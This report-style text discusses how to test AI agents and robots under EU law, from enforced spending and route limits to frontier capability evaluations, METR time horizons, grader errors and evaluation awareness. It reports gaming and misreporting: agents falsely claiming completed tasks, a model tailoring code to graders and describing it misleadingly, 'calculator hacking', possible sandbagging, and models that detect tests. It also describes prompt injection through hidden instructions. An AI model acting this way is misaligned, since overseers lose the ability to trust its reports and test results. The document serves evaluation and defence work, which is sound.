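The Regulation's technical requirements refer to autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" rather than "robot" or "AI", and they limit what a machine may learn (Mahler, 2024, *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*). The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

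A self-evolving machine that works with some autonomy must stay within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. If software performs the machine's safety functions, the machine must record data on the software's safety decisions and keep the data for a year. This partly addresses the problem described by Ståhl and Romani, in which a forklift leaves no record that the driver or a safety representative could use to find the cause. But under European Union law, the only purpose of these records is to demonstrate conformity at a national authority's request, so the driver may still not see them.

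The European Parliament lists self-evolving safety components, and machines that contain them, among the products that need a third-party assessment, but the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale or also models that the manufacturer trains and then freezes before sale. Most machine-learning products are frozen models. Under the narrower reading, a weeding robot with a frozen person detector might not need assessment by a notified body, even though its detector could miss people as easily as one that keeps learning.

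More rules will follow as AI requirements for machinery move into this Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) lists automatic anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect humans as examples of AI that affects safety. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the amendment, which says the new requirements must also reflect the AI Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

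Two existing rules may be more useful for the farm's agent than the rules on learning. Connecting another device to a machine, even remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. An autonomous mobile machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when it receives orders through remote supervision. The robot's maker therefore cannot rely on the agent to send sensible commands, and a laboratory can test the robot by sending it nonsensical ones.

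The European Union also restricts remote supervision. A human supervisor may use this function only to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not operate while the function is inactive. Because the farm's envelope also lets the agent reroute the robot, the manufacturer would probably need a separate interface for rerouting, for instance one that loads a new route while the robot is standing still. An employee would still have to be the supervisor, because the Regulation defines a supervisor as a person.

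### Limits on what software can do

The software equivalent of a safety function is a limit that works even if the model does not follow its instructions. Nannini and colleagues do not regard a prompt such as "do not delete files" as a security control, because a malicious message or the model's own behaviour can override it. They want the program that carries out the agent's actions to make the forbidden command unavailable. For example, an agent that summarises e-mail should get read-only access to the inbox, so it cannot send or delete anything.

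The farm's agent has to send some messages, so it needs more than read-only access to the mailbox. But it could have read-only access to the weather service and the robot's maintenance records. It could have write access to the robot's schedule but not to the safety settings. A payment program could enforce the spending cap, and a mail program could check addresses against the list of known contacts.

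Some permitted actions are hard to undo. Nannini and colleagues name e-mails to third parties, payments, changes to live databases and software releases. If a review afterwards would leave too much risk, a person must be able to intervene beforehand, for example by confirming the action. The agent can continue other work in the meantime. While the farmer considers an order for a new pump, it can keep planning the weeding if that does not depend on the pump.

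Logs should distinguish what a person started from what the agent started. They also have to come from a source other than the agent. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. If the farm's agent reports that it has stopped the robot, the engineer should check the robot.

Providers may eventually get a standard for such limits. prEN 18282 is the draft European standard on cybersecurity under the AI Act. Because the text was confidential in early 2026, Nannini and colleagues infer from the Act what it must address:

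- The agent must not give users more rights than they have. A seasonal worker who may not order diesel should not be able to get it by asking the agent.
- Access controls must operate where the model cannot get around them.
- Open-ended abilities, such as running any program the agent writes, need restrictions.

The final text may differ. The standard is for high-risk systems, so the farm's provider might never have to follow it. The international standard ISO/IEC 27090 covers some of the same threats, but it is guidance without testable requirements, so a laboratory cannot pass or fail an agent against it.

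### Conformance checks and fault injection

A conformance check compares what the limit does with what its written rule requires. The engineer can do this without the model, using a script that sends commands directly to the payment program. The script tries orders of 499.99, 500.00 and 500.01 euros, orders in another currency, an order where delivery costs push the total over the cap, a contract that renews every month, and malformed commands. If the payment program blocks every forbidden order from the script, it should also block the same orders from the agent, whatever led the agent to place them.

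Testing a limit enforced by a program with a fixed rule takes much less work than testing the agent's judgement. The program normally gives the same answer to the same order, so the engineer doesn't need 300 repetitions. If the program is short, the engineer can also inspect all its code, which nobody can usefully do with a large language model.

Fault injection then shows what happens when something breaks. The engineer crashes the payment program, sets its clock back a day, fills the disk that holds the log, or cuts the radio link while the robot is partway along a row. An order should fail if the payment program cannot check it. In another test, the engineer lets the supplier accept an order of 450 euros but blocks the confirmation. If the agent tries again and the supplier accepts the second order, the farm has spent 900 euros without exceeding the cap on either order.

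Finally, the engineer should assume that the model is working against the farm, because the agent may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an e-mail. To test this, a hostile script, or a person with the agent's exact permissions, tries to exceed the limits by any route. The most likely weak point is a route that the provider forgot. For example, the cap on the two suppliers' pages does little if the agent can buy elsewhere through a web browser with a stored bank card. The result therefore depends on a complete list of the agent's connections, which is hard to draw up if the agent has permission to run arbitrary programs.

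### Which of the farm's limits a laboratory can verify

The farm's envelope contains limits of both kinds. Some need only a comparison of numbers or addresses, and others depend on judging a situation.

| Limit | What a laboratory can verify fully | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Larger orders need approval | No order above 500 euros goes through without it | Whether the farmer reads the order before approving it |
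| Messages to strangers need approval | Without it, mail goes only to listed addresses | Whether the message suits the contact |
| No changes to safety settings | The agent's interface offers no such command | Faults elsewhere in the robot |
| Robot stays in mapped fields | The software rejects routes outside the map | Errors in the map or the robot's position |
| Slopes of up to 10% | The software rejects routes that are too steep on the map | Ruts and banks missing from the map |
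| Robot stops for people | Stopping time and response to injected faults | Whether the detector recognises everybody |
| E-mail only about deliveries, visits and access | Messages that the checker flags go to the farmer | Whether the checker understands the subject |

"Fully" applies only to the tested version and the listed connections. Within that scope, the provider can make claims about the limits in the first three rows that hold even for tasks nobody has thought of. For the last two rows, the engineer can report only how often the detector or checker worked in the test. The map limits fall in between, because surveying the fields can reduce the remaining error.

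The engineer can also verify that the software correctly enforces a badly chosen limit. The envelope caps each order at 500 euros but sets no daily total, so the agent could place 20 orders of 499 euros and spend 9,980. The software would still pass a conformance check because it does what the rule requires. If the envelope also capped spending at 1,000 euros a day and the farmer checked the account once a week, the agent could waste at most 7,000 euros between checks. This guarantee is modest, but it covers every purchase the agent could make.

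### Harm from permitted actions

An agent can cause harm without exceeding any of these limits. If the farm later adds a sprayer to the robot and somebody fills its tank with the wrong herbicide, the robot can kill the beet while staying in the right field and within its speed and force limits. The sprayer could also comply with European Union rules, which require makers of pesticide machinery to test how accurately it applies the product and to prevent drift. To identify the product in the tank, the rules require, where appropriate, a mounting on which the operator can put its name, and instructions telling the operator to keep that name up to date.

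A hospital's purchasing agent could make a similar mistake by ordering a drug at ten times the usual strength from an approved supplier for 80 euros. The spending cap would allow the order because the price doesn't reflect the danger to a patient.

Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and colleagues, which found that current defences do not prevent agents from doing harm with permissions they legitimately hold. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also leaves a gap. It can require an agent that is not high-risk to resist attackers, but it can't require that the agent do no harm in normal operation.

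Combinations of permitted actions are even harder to test. The farm's agent might tell a contractor that the north field will be free of machines on Friday morning, then start the robot there that morning. Each action is permitted, but together they send a worker into the robot's path and leave the person detector as the only protection. If the agent has 20 kinds of permitted action, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five, even ignoring what the messages contain. To find the dangerous ones, the engineer has to imagine scenarios again, which testing the limits was supposed to avoid.

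Verified limits cannot rule out such harm, but narrowing the agent's permissions can reduce the remaining combinations to a tolerable set. The sprayer could stay locked until somebody scans an approved product's barcode. The hospital could restrict its agent to a list of drugs with fixed strengths and quantities. The farm's software could block the robot from starting in any field to which the agent has promised access that morning, provided those promises are recorded in the robot's schedule.

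Each of these rules makes the agent less useful. Suppose the farm places 40 orders a month, of which 36 cost less than 500 euros. With only the 500-euro cap, the farmer has to approve the other four. If the agent is also limited to a list of 30 familiar products, and 24 orders meet both rules, the farmer has to approve 16. The list would stop some bad purchases, but it would also delay orders for the occasional spare part that the farmer bought a general-purpose agent to find.

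Permissions that change during the work block less useful work than fixed ones. Nannini and colleagues describe giving an agent credentials only for the action it is about to take, and restricting it further when its input is less trustworthy. The farm's agent could lose access to the order pages whenever it is handling a message from a stranger, and an engineer could fully verify that rule. The rule would stop the agent from acting on a fraudulent invoice, but also on a genuine offer from a new dealer who has the one bearing the robot needs in May.

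## Testing for dangerous capabilities

The farm's payment program can enforce the 500-euro cap only if the agent cannot break into the program. The engineer's scripts try the attacks the engineer thought of, but a strong model might find a fault nobody had noticed. To judge how likely that is, someone has to measure how good the model is at attacking software. Product testers don't normally do this, but frontier evaluators do.

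A product tester uses the agent as the customer will and checks whether it meets an acceptance criterion. A frontier evaluator instead tests what the model could do for a determined user. If the model breaks into a server only after two weeks of elicitation (work to bring out its full ability), the evaluator still counts it as capable of the break-in.

### From threat model to decision

Evaluators start with a threat model, a description of how an AI model could contribute to severe harm and who would be involved. In one threat model, AI speeds up AI development. If each AI model helps build the next, models could improve faster than people can test them and prepare safeguards.

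The evaluators then choose tasks that indicate whether the threat is real. They cannot let a model run an AI company for a year, so they test smaller parts of the work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in this way before its release. One important task was the "Budget NanoGPT Speedrun", in which the model tries to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Based on the test results and information from Anthropic, METR concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but that it probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

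The choice of scaffold affects how well a model does on such tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the organisation's usual procedure. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choosing a scaffold and fixing failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model on a larger, separate set to avoid tuning the scaffold to the tasks they score. Elicitation can go much further. Evaluators can train the model on similar tasks, train it to stop refusing harmful requests, or let it make a hundred attempts and keep the best.

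Evaluators need a human baseline to interpret the scores. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of experience to do the tasks under much the same conditions, and takes the geometric mean of the completion times of successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours of human work.

For some threats, it is more useful to compare people who have the model with people who do not. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities from more than 100 contributors, calls for such "uplift studies" on biological and chemical weapons, to measure how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. The method also works for harmless tasks. In the pilot study in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older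 Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that gives a language model extra training. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, or 1.8 times the speed.

A program usually scores the runs. METR's staff then look for runs in which the model exploited a loophole, for example by changing the timer instead of speeding up the code. They also check whether the model had a large enough budget, since a run that uses up its budget halfway doesn't show what the model can do.

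The last two steps are the threshold and the decision. A threshold is a result that the developer has said in advance it will treat as a change in risk, which may require stronger safeguards or a delayed release. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains one of Anthropic's thresholds. Overall progress in capabilities has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI, rather than more computing power, has to be a plausible cause. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

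METR had spent months investigating the question inside Anthropic. Its central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

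The interval includes the threshold, so the decision depends on the rule for doubtful results, as it did for the weeding robot that scored just above its limit. A cautious laboratory would fail that robot because the low end of its interval is below the limit. A cautious AI company would treat its threshold as crossed because the high end of the interval is above 2. If the company waited until the low end reached 2, the central estimate would by then be about 3, assuming the interval stayed the same width relative to the estimate.

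### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, combines results from many tasks into one number. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. (The model itself usually works several times faster.) METR fits this curve to the results:

success probability = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human needs to complete a task, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. Each halving of t multiplies the odds of success by e^β.

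Suppose h is 16 hours and β is 0.6, so each halving multiplies the odds by about 1.8. For a task of eight hours, the odds are 1.8 to 1, or 65%. For 99%, the odds have to be 99 to 1. That takes ln 99 ÷ 0.6, or about 7.7 halvings, which brings 16 hours down to about 5 minutes. The same curve gives these values:

| Success probability | Human working time |
|---|---|
| 5% | 480 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
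| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | 32 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 20 seconds |

(With natural logarithms, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses, β would be 0.87 for the same curve.)

The published values have risen quickly. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update in November, which includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. With h at 40 hours and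 β still at 0.6, the curve would reach 99% at 12 minutes.

The warning about 16 hours was necessary because the older set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the newest models could do most of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell from 12 hours to just over seven.

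The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

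### Using a time horizon as evidence of reliability

The five-minute figure in the table's 99% row is extrapolated from a curve with an assumed shape, not measured by giving a model hundreds of five-minute tasks and counting the failures. A few results can change the curve a good deal. The formula treats failures on very easy tasks as nearly impossible, so when models occasionally fail them, the fitted curve becomes flatter. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the data now described a better model, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. If both curves are extended, the 99% horizon rises from less than half a minute to around four minutes.

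The five-minute figure is doubtful for another reason. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that, for tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, the time needed hardly predicts how difficult the task is for AI. A model may therefore do little better on a five-minute task than on a half-hour one, whereas METR's formula assumes that performance improves steadily as tasks get shorter.

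METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If the scoring program rejects correct answers on one task in a hundred, even a perfect model cannot score above 99%.

Even if the curve were exactly right, an agent with a time horizon of 16 hours would fail on one five-minute e-mail in a hundred. For a farmer whose agent answers 40 messages a day, that is two failures in a five-day week. METR's tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. An engineer would learn more about how well the agent writes to the farm's neighbours from 300 test messages based on the farm's own mail than from the time horizon.

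An agent may also succeed consistently at some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the farm gives its agent the same long job every week, the agent may well succeed every time or fail every time, and the farmer cannot tell which from the horizon.

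Models with high capability scores can also do disappointing work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap comes from comparing different tasks, and Naam used extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements. But a buyer who wants an agent for untidy everyday tasks is also comparing benchmarks with real work.

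### Why a weak test makes a model look safe

The top row of the table matters most for an attacker. If a model succeeds in only 5% of attempts to break into a server, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. That success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, although it would be far too low for ordering seed.

A testing mistake that weakens an agent's performance counts against it in a product test but in its favour in a test for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a tester gives the farm's agent a badly written description of the ordering tool, and the agent fails to order any seed. The provider will complain, correct the description and ask for another test. If a similar mistake stops the agent from breaking into a supplier's server, the model looks safe, and the provider has no commercial reason to complain.

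One clear success shows that a model has a dangerous capability, but a model that fails every test may still have it. The model might succeed with a larger budget, different evaluators or a better scaffold, which somebody may build a month later. It might also be deliberately performing below its ability. Evaluators therefore have to report how hard they tried to elicit the capability, as well as the score.

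Evaluators can try too hard to draw out dangerous capabilities. With the developer's help, they can spend large sums on computing time and train the model in ways that no thief or saboteur could, so the result may exaggerate the danger of the model on sale. This can delay a useful product or lead to unnecessary restrictions. But the developer will notice those problems and can ask for a review, while a missed capability may be discovered only when somebody uses it.

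### The joint testing exercise of July 2025

Government institutes have jointly tried to work out how to test agents. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published its third joint testing exercise in July 2025. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led it, together with bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

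Singapore led one strand of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the other, on hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests. The main aim was to improve the testing methods. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that small changes in an evaluation's design can significantly affect its results.

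*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fraud and leakage strand, which tested whether agents behave safely rather than the limits of their capabilities. Two models, working as agents with a simple scaffold and simulated tools, received 156 tasks once in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file with a hidden malicious instruction, or left out something important, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a message.

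The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. These figures combine different kinds of failure. On the tasks with missing information, an agent failed if it leaked a password, refused the harmless task or could not operate the tools. In English, agents could not carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The smaller model's low score may therefore partly reflect poor tool use, and an agent with this weakness could become more dangerous once its tool use improves.

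Some passes were just as misleading. The testers hid a few of the malicious instructions in website text or Twitter profiles, and the agents passed because they copied these as ordinary text and did not act on them. Seah and colleagues want more realistic attacks in future tests, since an agent that ignores a badly made attack might obey a better one.

The participants also varied some of the settings. South Korea's institute changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It ran the tests five times at each step and found no significant difference. Model size had a clearer effect. Larger models usually passed more tasks, with one exception that nobody could fully explain.

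The tools caused further problems. A simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not accept a common form of query that works on the real site. Agents kept using that form, and their searches failed. Translation caused similar faults, for example when a name changed in the task but not in the tool the task referred to.

The choice of judge affected the scores as well. Two language models judged every run, and people then judged the same runs. One model disagreed with the people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the people. In one case, they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. A facility that relied on a model's judgments could easily report too few failures, so it would need people to check at least a sample of runs in every language it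 tests.

### Evaluation duties in European Union law

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model cause harm. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

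The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which is voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the Act itself pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the Code demands extensive measures against it. Appendix 3 of its chapter on safety and security covers how signatories evaluate their models:

- **Rigour:** The results have to be sound within the test, informative about behaviour outside it and reproducible.
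- **Elicitation:** Evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art methods, which can include better scaffolds, more computing time and extra training. They have to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and the tools the model will have in expected use.
- **Safeguards:** Evaluators also test how well the protections around the model work, including against people who try to get past them.
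- **Resources:** Evaluation teams need suitable expertise, enough time and computing power, and adequate access to the model.
- **Outside evaluators:** Independent evaluators take part too, with some exceptions, for instance for models similar to one that the provider has already shown to be safe enough.

The elicitation rule directly addresses the problem of weak tests. It also gives evaluators a sensible stopping point. If the threat model concerns a criminal gang, they have to try as hard as a capable gang would, and can then stop.

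Appendix 3 contains no pass mark. Signatories to the Code define their own levels of risk in advance and decide which they will accept. A provider can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not give a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard does.

These duties apply to the model's provider. The company that fits the farm's agent to the weeding robot normally has none of them, although it builds the scaffold and connects the tools. The model's evaluators can allow for typical tools, such as a web browser or a mailbox, but they have never seen the farm's payment program. Somebody else has to test the model with the farm's scaffold and tools, and a sector laboratory could do part of that testing.

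### What a sector laboratory could host

The four European facilities could use their sites and their contacts with sector experts for some steps of a frontier evaluation.

| Part of the evaluation | What a sector laboratory could provide | What it would need from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Knowledge of how a farm, hospital or factory could come to harm | Specialists in weapons, crime and AI, sometimes with access to secret information |
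| Tasks | Realistic copies of robot controls, order systems and hospital networks | People who can design attacks on them |
| Scaffold and elicitation | Computers and staff to run the tests | Engineers who know the newest models, and sometimes permission to train them |
| Human baseline | Farmers, nurses and technicians who do the tasks against the clock | Skilled hackers or biologists for dangerous tasks |
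| Scoring | Experts who can judge work in their own field | People who can spot loopholes in long logs |
| Threshold and decision | Advice on likely damage in the sector | The model's developer or an authority |

Human baselines and uplift studies are probably the best match for these facilities. A facility that can organise a weeding trial can recruit 40 technicians, assign them at random to two groups and time them repairing a fault in a robot. It would use much the same method to test whether a model helps people disable the robot's safety functions, although that study would need much stricter rules on who may see the results.

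Elicitation is the hardest part to add. Engineers learn it by working constantly with new models, and a laboratory that tests an agent twice a year would fall behind. The laboratory also cannot yet leave test design to AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. A sector laboratory would therefore do better to invite a specialist team than to set up its own.

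Even without such a team, the facility can use the results of frontier evaluations in its own tests. If the model's developer reports that the model can find unknown faults in ordinary business software, simple scripts are not enough to test the farm's payment program, so the facility should hire a security specialist to attack it with the model's help. If the model is weak at hacking even after strong elicitation, the scripts and a code inspection may be enough for a small farm.

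Hosting such work would also make the facility a target, because a hacking test, unlike a weeding trial, may produce a working method for taking over a robot that hundreds of farms use. Bengio and colleagues list secure infrastructure for evaluations among the subjects that need more research. At the very least, the test network must have no connection to the facility's other systems, and staff need a procedure for telling the robot's manufacturer about a fault before anybody publishes it.

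## Checking whether test results predict behaviour in use

Suppose the farm's agent has passed every test so far. It made no mistakes in 300 simulated conversations, the payment program blocked every forbidden order, and a security specialist could not break in. The farmer will now use the agent in a different place, with different people and no engineer watching, and needs to know whether the results will hold there. Well-chosen scenarios and many runs help only if the scores predict how the agent will behave in use.

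### Contaminated test data

A test is contaminated if the model was trained on its questions or answers. AI developers train on much of the public internet, so anything a laboratory publishes may end up in the next model's training data. For example, a robot maker can train on the plant images that the ACRE competition published.

Contamination shows up as a higher score on published questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. Suppose the farm's agent correctly answers 92% of 200 published questions about sugar beet, but only 81% of 200 new ones. The gap is 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 18, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the new questions may be harder. The engineer can check this by giving both sets to a few agronomists, or to an older model trained before the published set came out.

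An agent with a web browser can also look up the answers during the test, so the engineer has to block the relevant pages or read the logs.

The usual remedy is to keep the test private, as the Swedish platform for mammogram programs does with its images. A facility that uses the same 300 e-mails for every client will gradually lose that protection, because clients fix the failures the report describes. It therefore needs to write new scenarios regularly. It can still publish its method and a few examples so that outsiders can judge the test. Tests on a freshly sown plot have less of this problem, because nobody can know in advance where the weeds will come up.

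### Scoring errors and gamed graders

Scoring programs contain ordinary errors. In one set of airline tasks, wrong answers in the key made almost half the tasks unusable. A capable agent can also find a way to score well without doing the work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had to speed up a program and the grader had known flaws. The model did much of the work outside the part that the grader measured, and it tailored its solution to the test cases.

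In other runs, the model's description of its solution did not match its code. The grader had correctly marked these runs as cheating, but the description was so plausible that peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader. A reviewer who reads only the agent's account can therefore make the scores less accurate.

This also happens outside tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes "calculator hacking", in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. On the farm, a grader that gives a point for every reply with a proposed date would reward an agent for putting a date in every reply, so the engineer should also check whether the agent entered the date in the robot's schedule.

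People should check the grader's passes as well as its failures. If the agent passes 285 of 300 runs, its apparent failure rate is 5%. Suppose an employee reads 60 of the passes, drawn at random, and finds three that should have failed. Then about 5% of all the passes are probably wrong, so the true failure rate is closer to 10%. With only 60 checks, this correction is rough, but it is better than trusting the grader.

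### Construct validity

A test score can be correct but described as measuring the wrong property. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found weaknesses in how the benchmarks define a property, choose tasks and score answers. These weaknesses undermine the claims people base on the results.

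If a facility counts the unauthorised promises in the farm agent's e-mails and reports the result as "safe communication", an evasive agent gets a perfect score. The opposite mistake occurred in the international testing exercise, where agents failed some safety tasks because they could not operate the tools.

An engineer can look for this problem by changing one thing at a time. Adding spelling mistakes to the e-mails should leave the score about the same, while giving the agent bad instructions about what it may promise should lower it. The engineer can also give the test to people. If an experienced farm secretary scores no better than a student in the first week of a summer job, the test probably measures something other than good correspondence.

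Tests based on real failures are more directly linked to use. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into tests. Improving results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is good evidence that the tests measured something relevant. Such tests cannot cover failures that have not happened yet.

### Results from a single site

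An agent's improvement at one site may not carry over to another. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the first version of the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop lost money within a month. It sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic then used better models and added oversight, including a second agent that acted as "CEO". Results improved in Anthropic's offices, but the agent later lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal.

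Two sites are too few to identify the cause. The journalists may have tried harder than ordinary customers to see what they could talk the agent into, which would make the newspaper an unusually tough site. But a farm's mailbox also receives letters from people who want things for free. Anthropic's improvements were real, though some of them may have worked only with customers like those in the company's own building.

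More runs at one site do not solve this. Suppose success rates vary between farms with a standard deviation of τ, and the engineer measures the rate at k farms almost exactly. The standard deviation of the error in predicting the next farm is then

τ × √(1 + 1/k)

If τ, the standard deviation of success rates between farms, is 6 points and the agent succeeds in 80% of runs at the one farm tested, the 95% range for another farm is about 63% to 97%. With five farms and the same average, it is about 67% to 93%. Testing more farms would never narrow the range much below 12 points either way, because farms differ. An engineer with only one site cannot estimate τ, so agrifoodTEF's sites in several countries are useful. The sites need to differ in who writes to the agent as well as in soil.

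### Volkswagen's engine software

A product can also do well because it detects the test. Car makers used to prove that an engine was clean by driving the car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected this test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. The software turned the exhaust cleaning fully on during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as United States law allowed.

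Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars carrying portable emissions-measuring equipment on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen that had passed in the laboratory emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road. US authorities made the case public in September 2015. The European Union, which had already been preparing on-road tests, made them part of the approval of new car types from September 2017. The car must drive for 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic with the equipment on board.

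An assessor can test agents in use, as in the road test. The agent does its normal work on a real farm, and an employee or hired tester occasionally sends it an unannounced test message. The farmer and the agent's provider agree to this beforehand, much as a shop chain agrees to visits from mystery shoppers.

The way investigators confirmed the fraud does not carry over to language models. Volkswagen's rule was written in code, so specialists who had the engine software could find it. A language model may learn in training to behave differently in tests without anyone writing such a rule or intending that behaviour. The disposition would then be spread over billions of numbers that researchers cannot yet read reliably.

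Testing facilities can sometimes influence whether a model behaves in a test as it does in use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activations, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. A facility that can reach the model only over the internet cannot make these adjustments. The method also worked on a disposition that researchers had planted, so the result is weaker evidence about dispositions nobody knows of.

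### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) was the first study to measure it systematically. Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 records of conversations and agent runs from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent runs.

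Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) corrected two weaknesses in that method in a newer benchmark, *EvalDetectBench*. They found that a question that works well for one model can be nearly useless for another, so they selected up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. They also found that the answers depended on which model had written the conversation. Every judge rated conversations by Claude models as more like real use. Mixing conversations from different models, as earlier researchers had done, could therefore change the ranking.

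Li and colleagues used 413 test records and 333 real ones. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling them apart, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found the ability to detect tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

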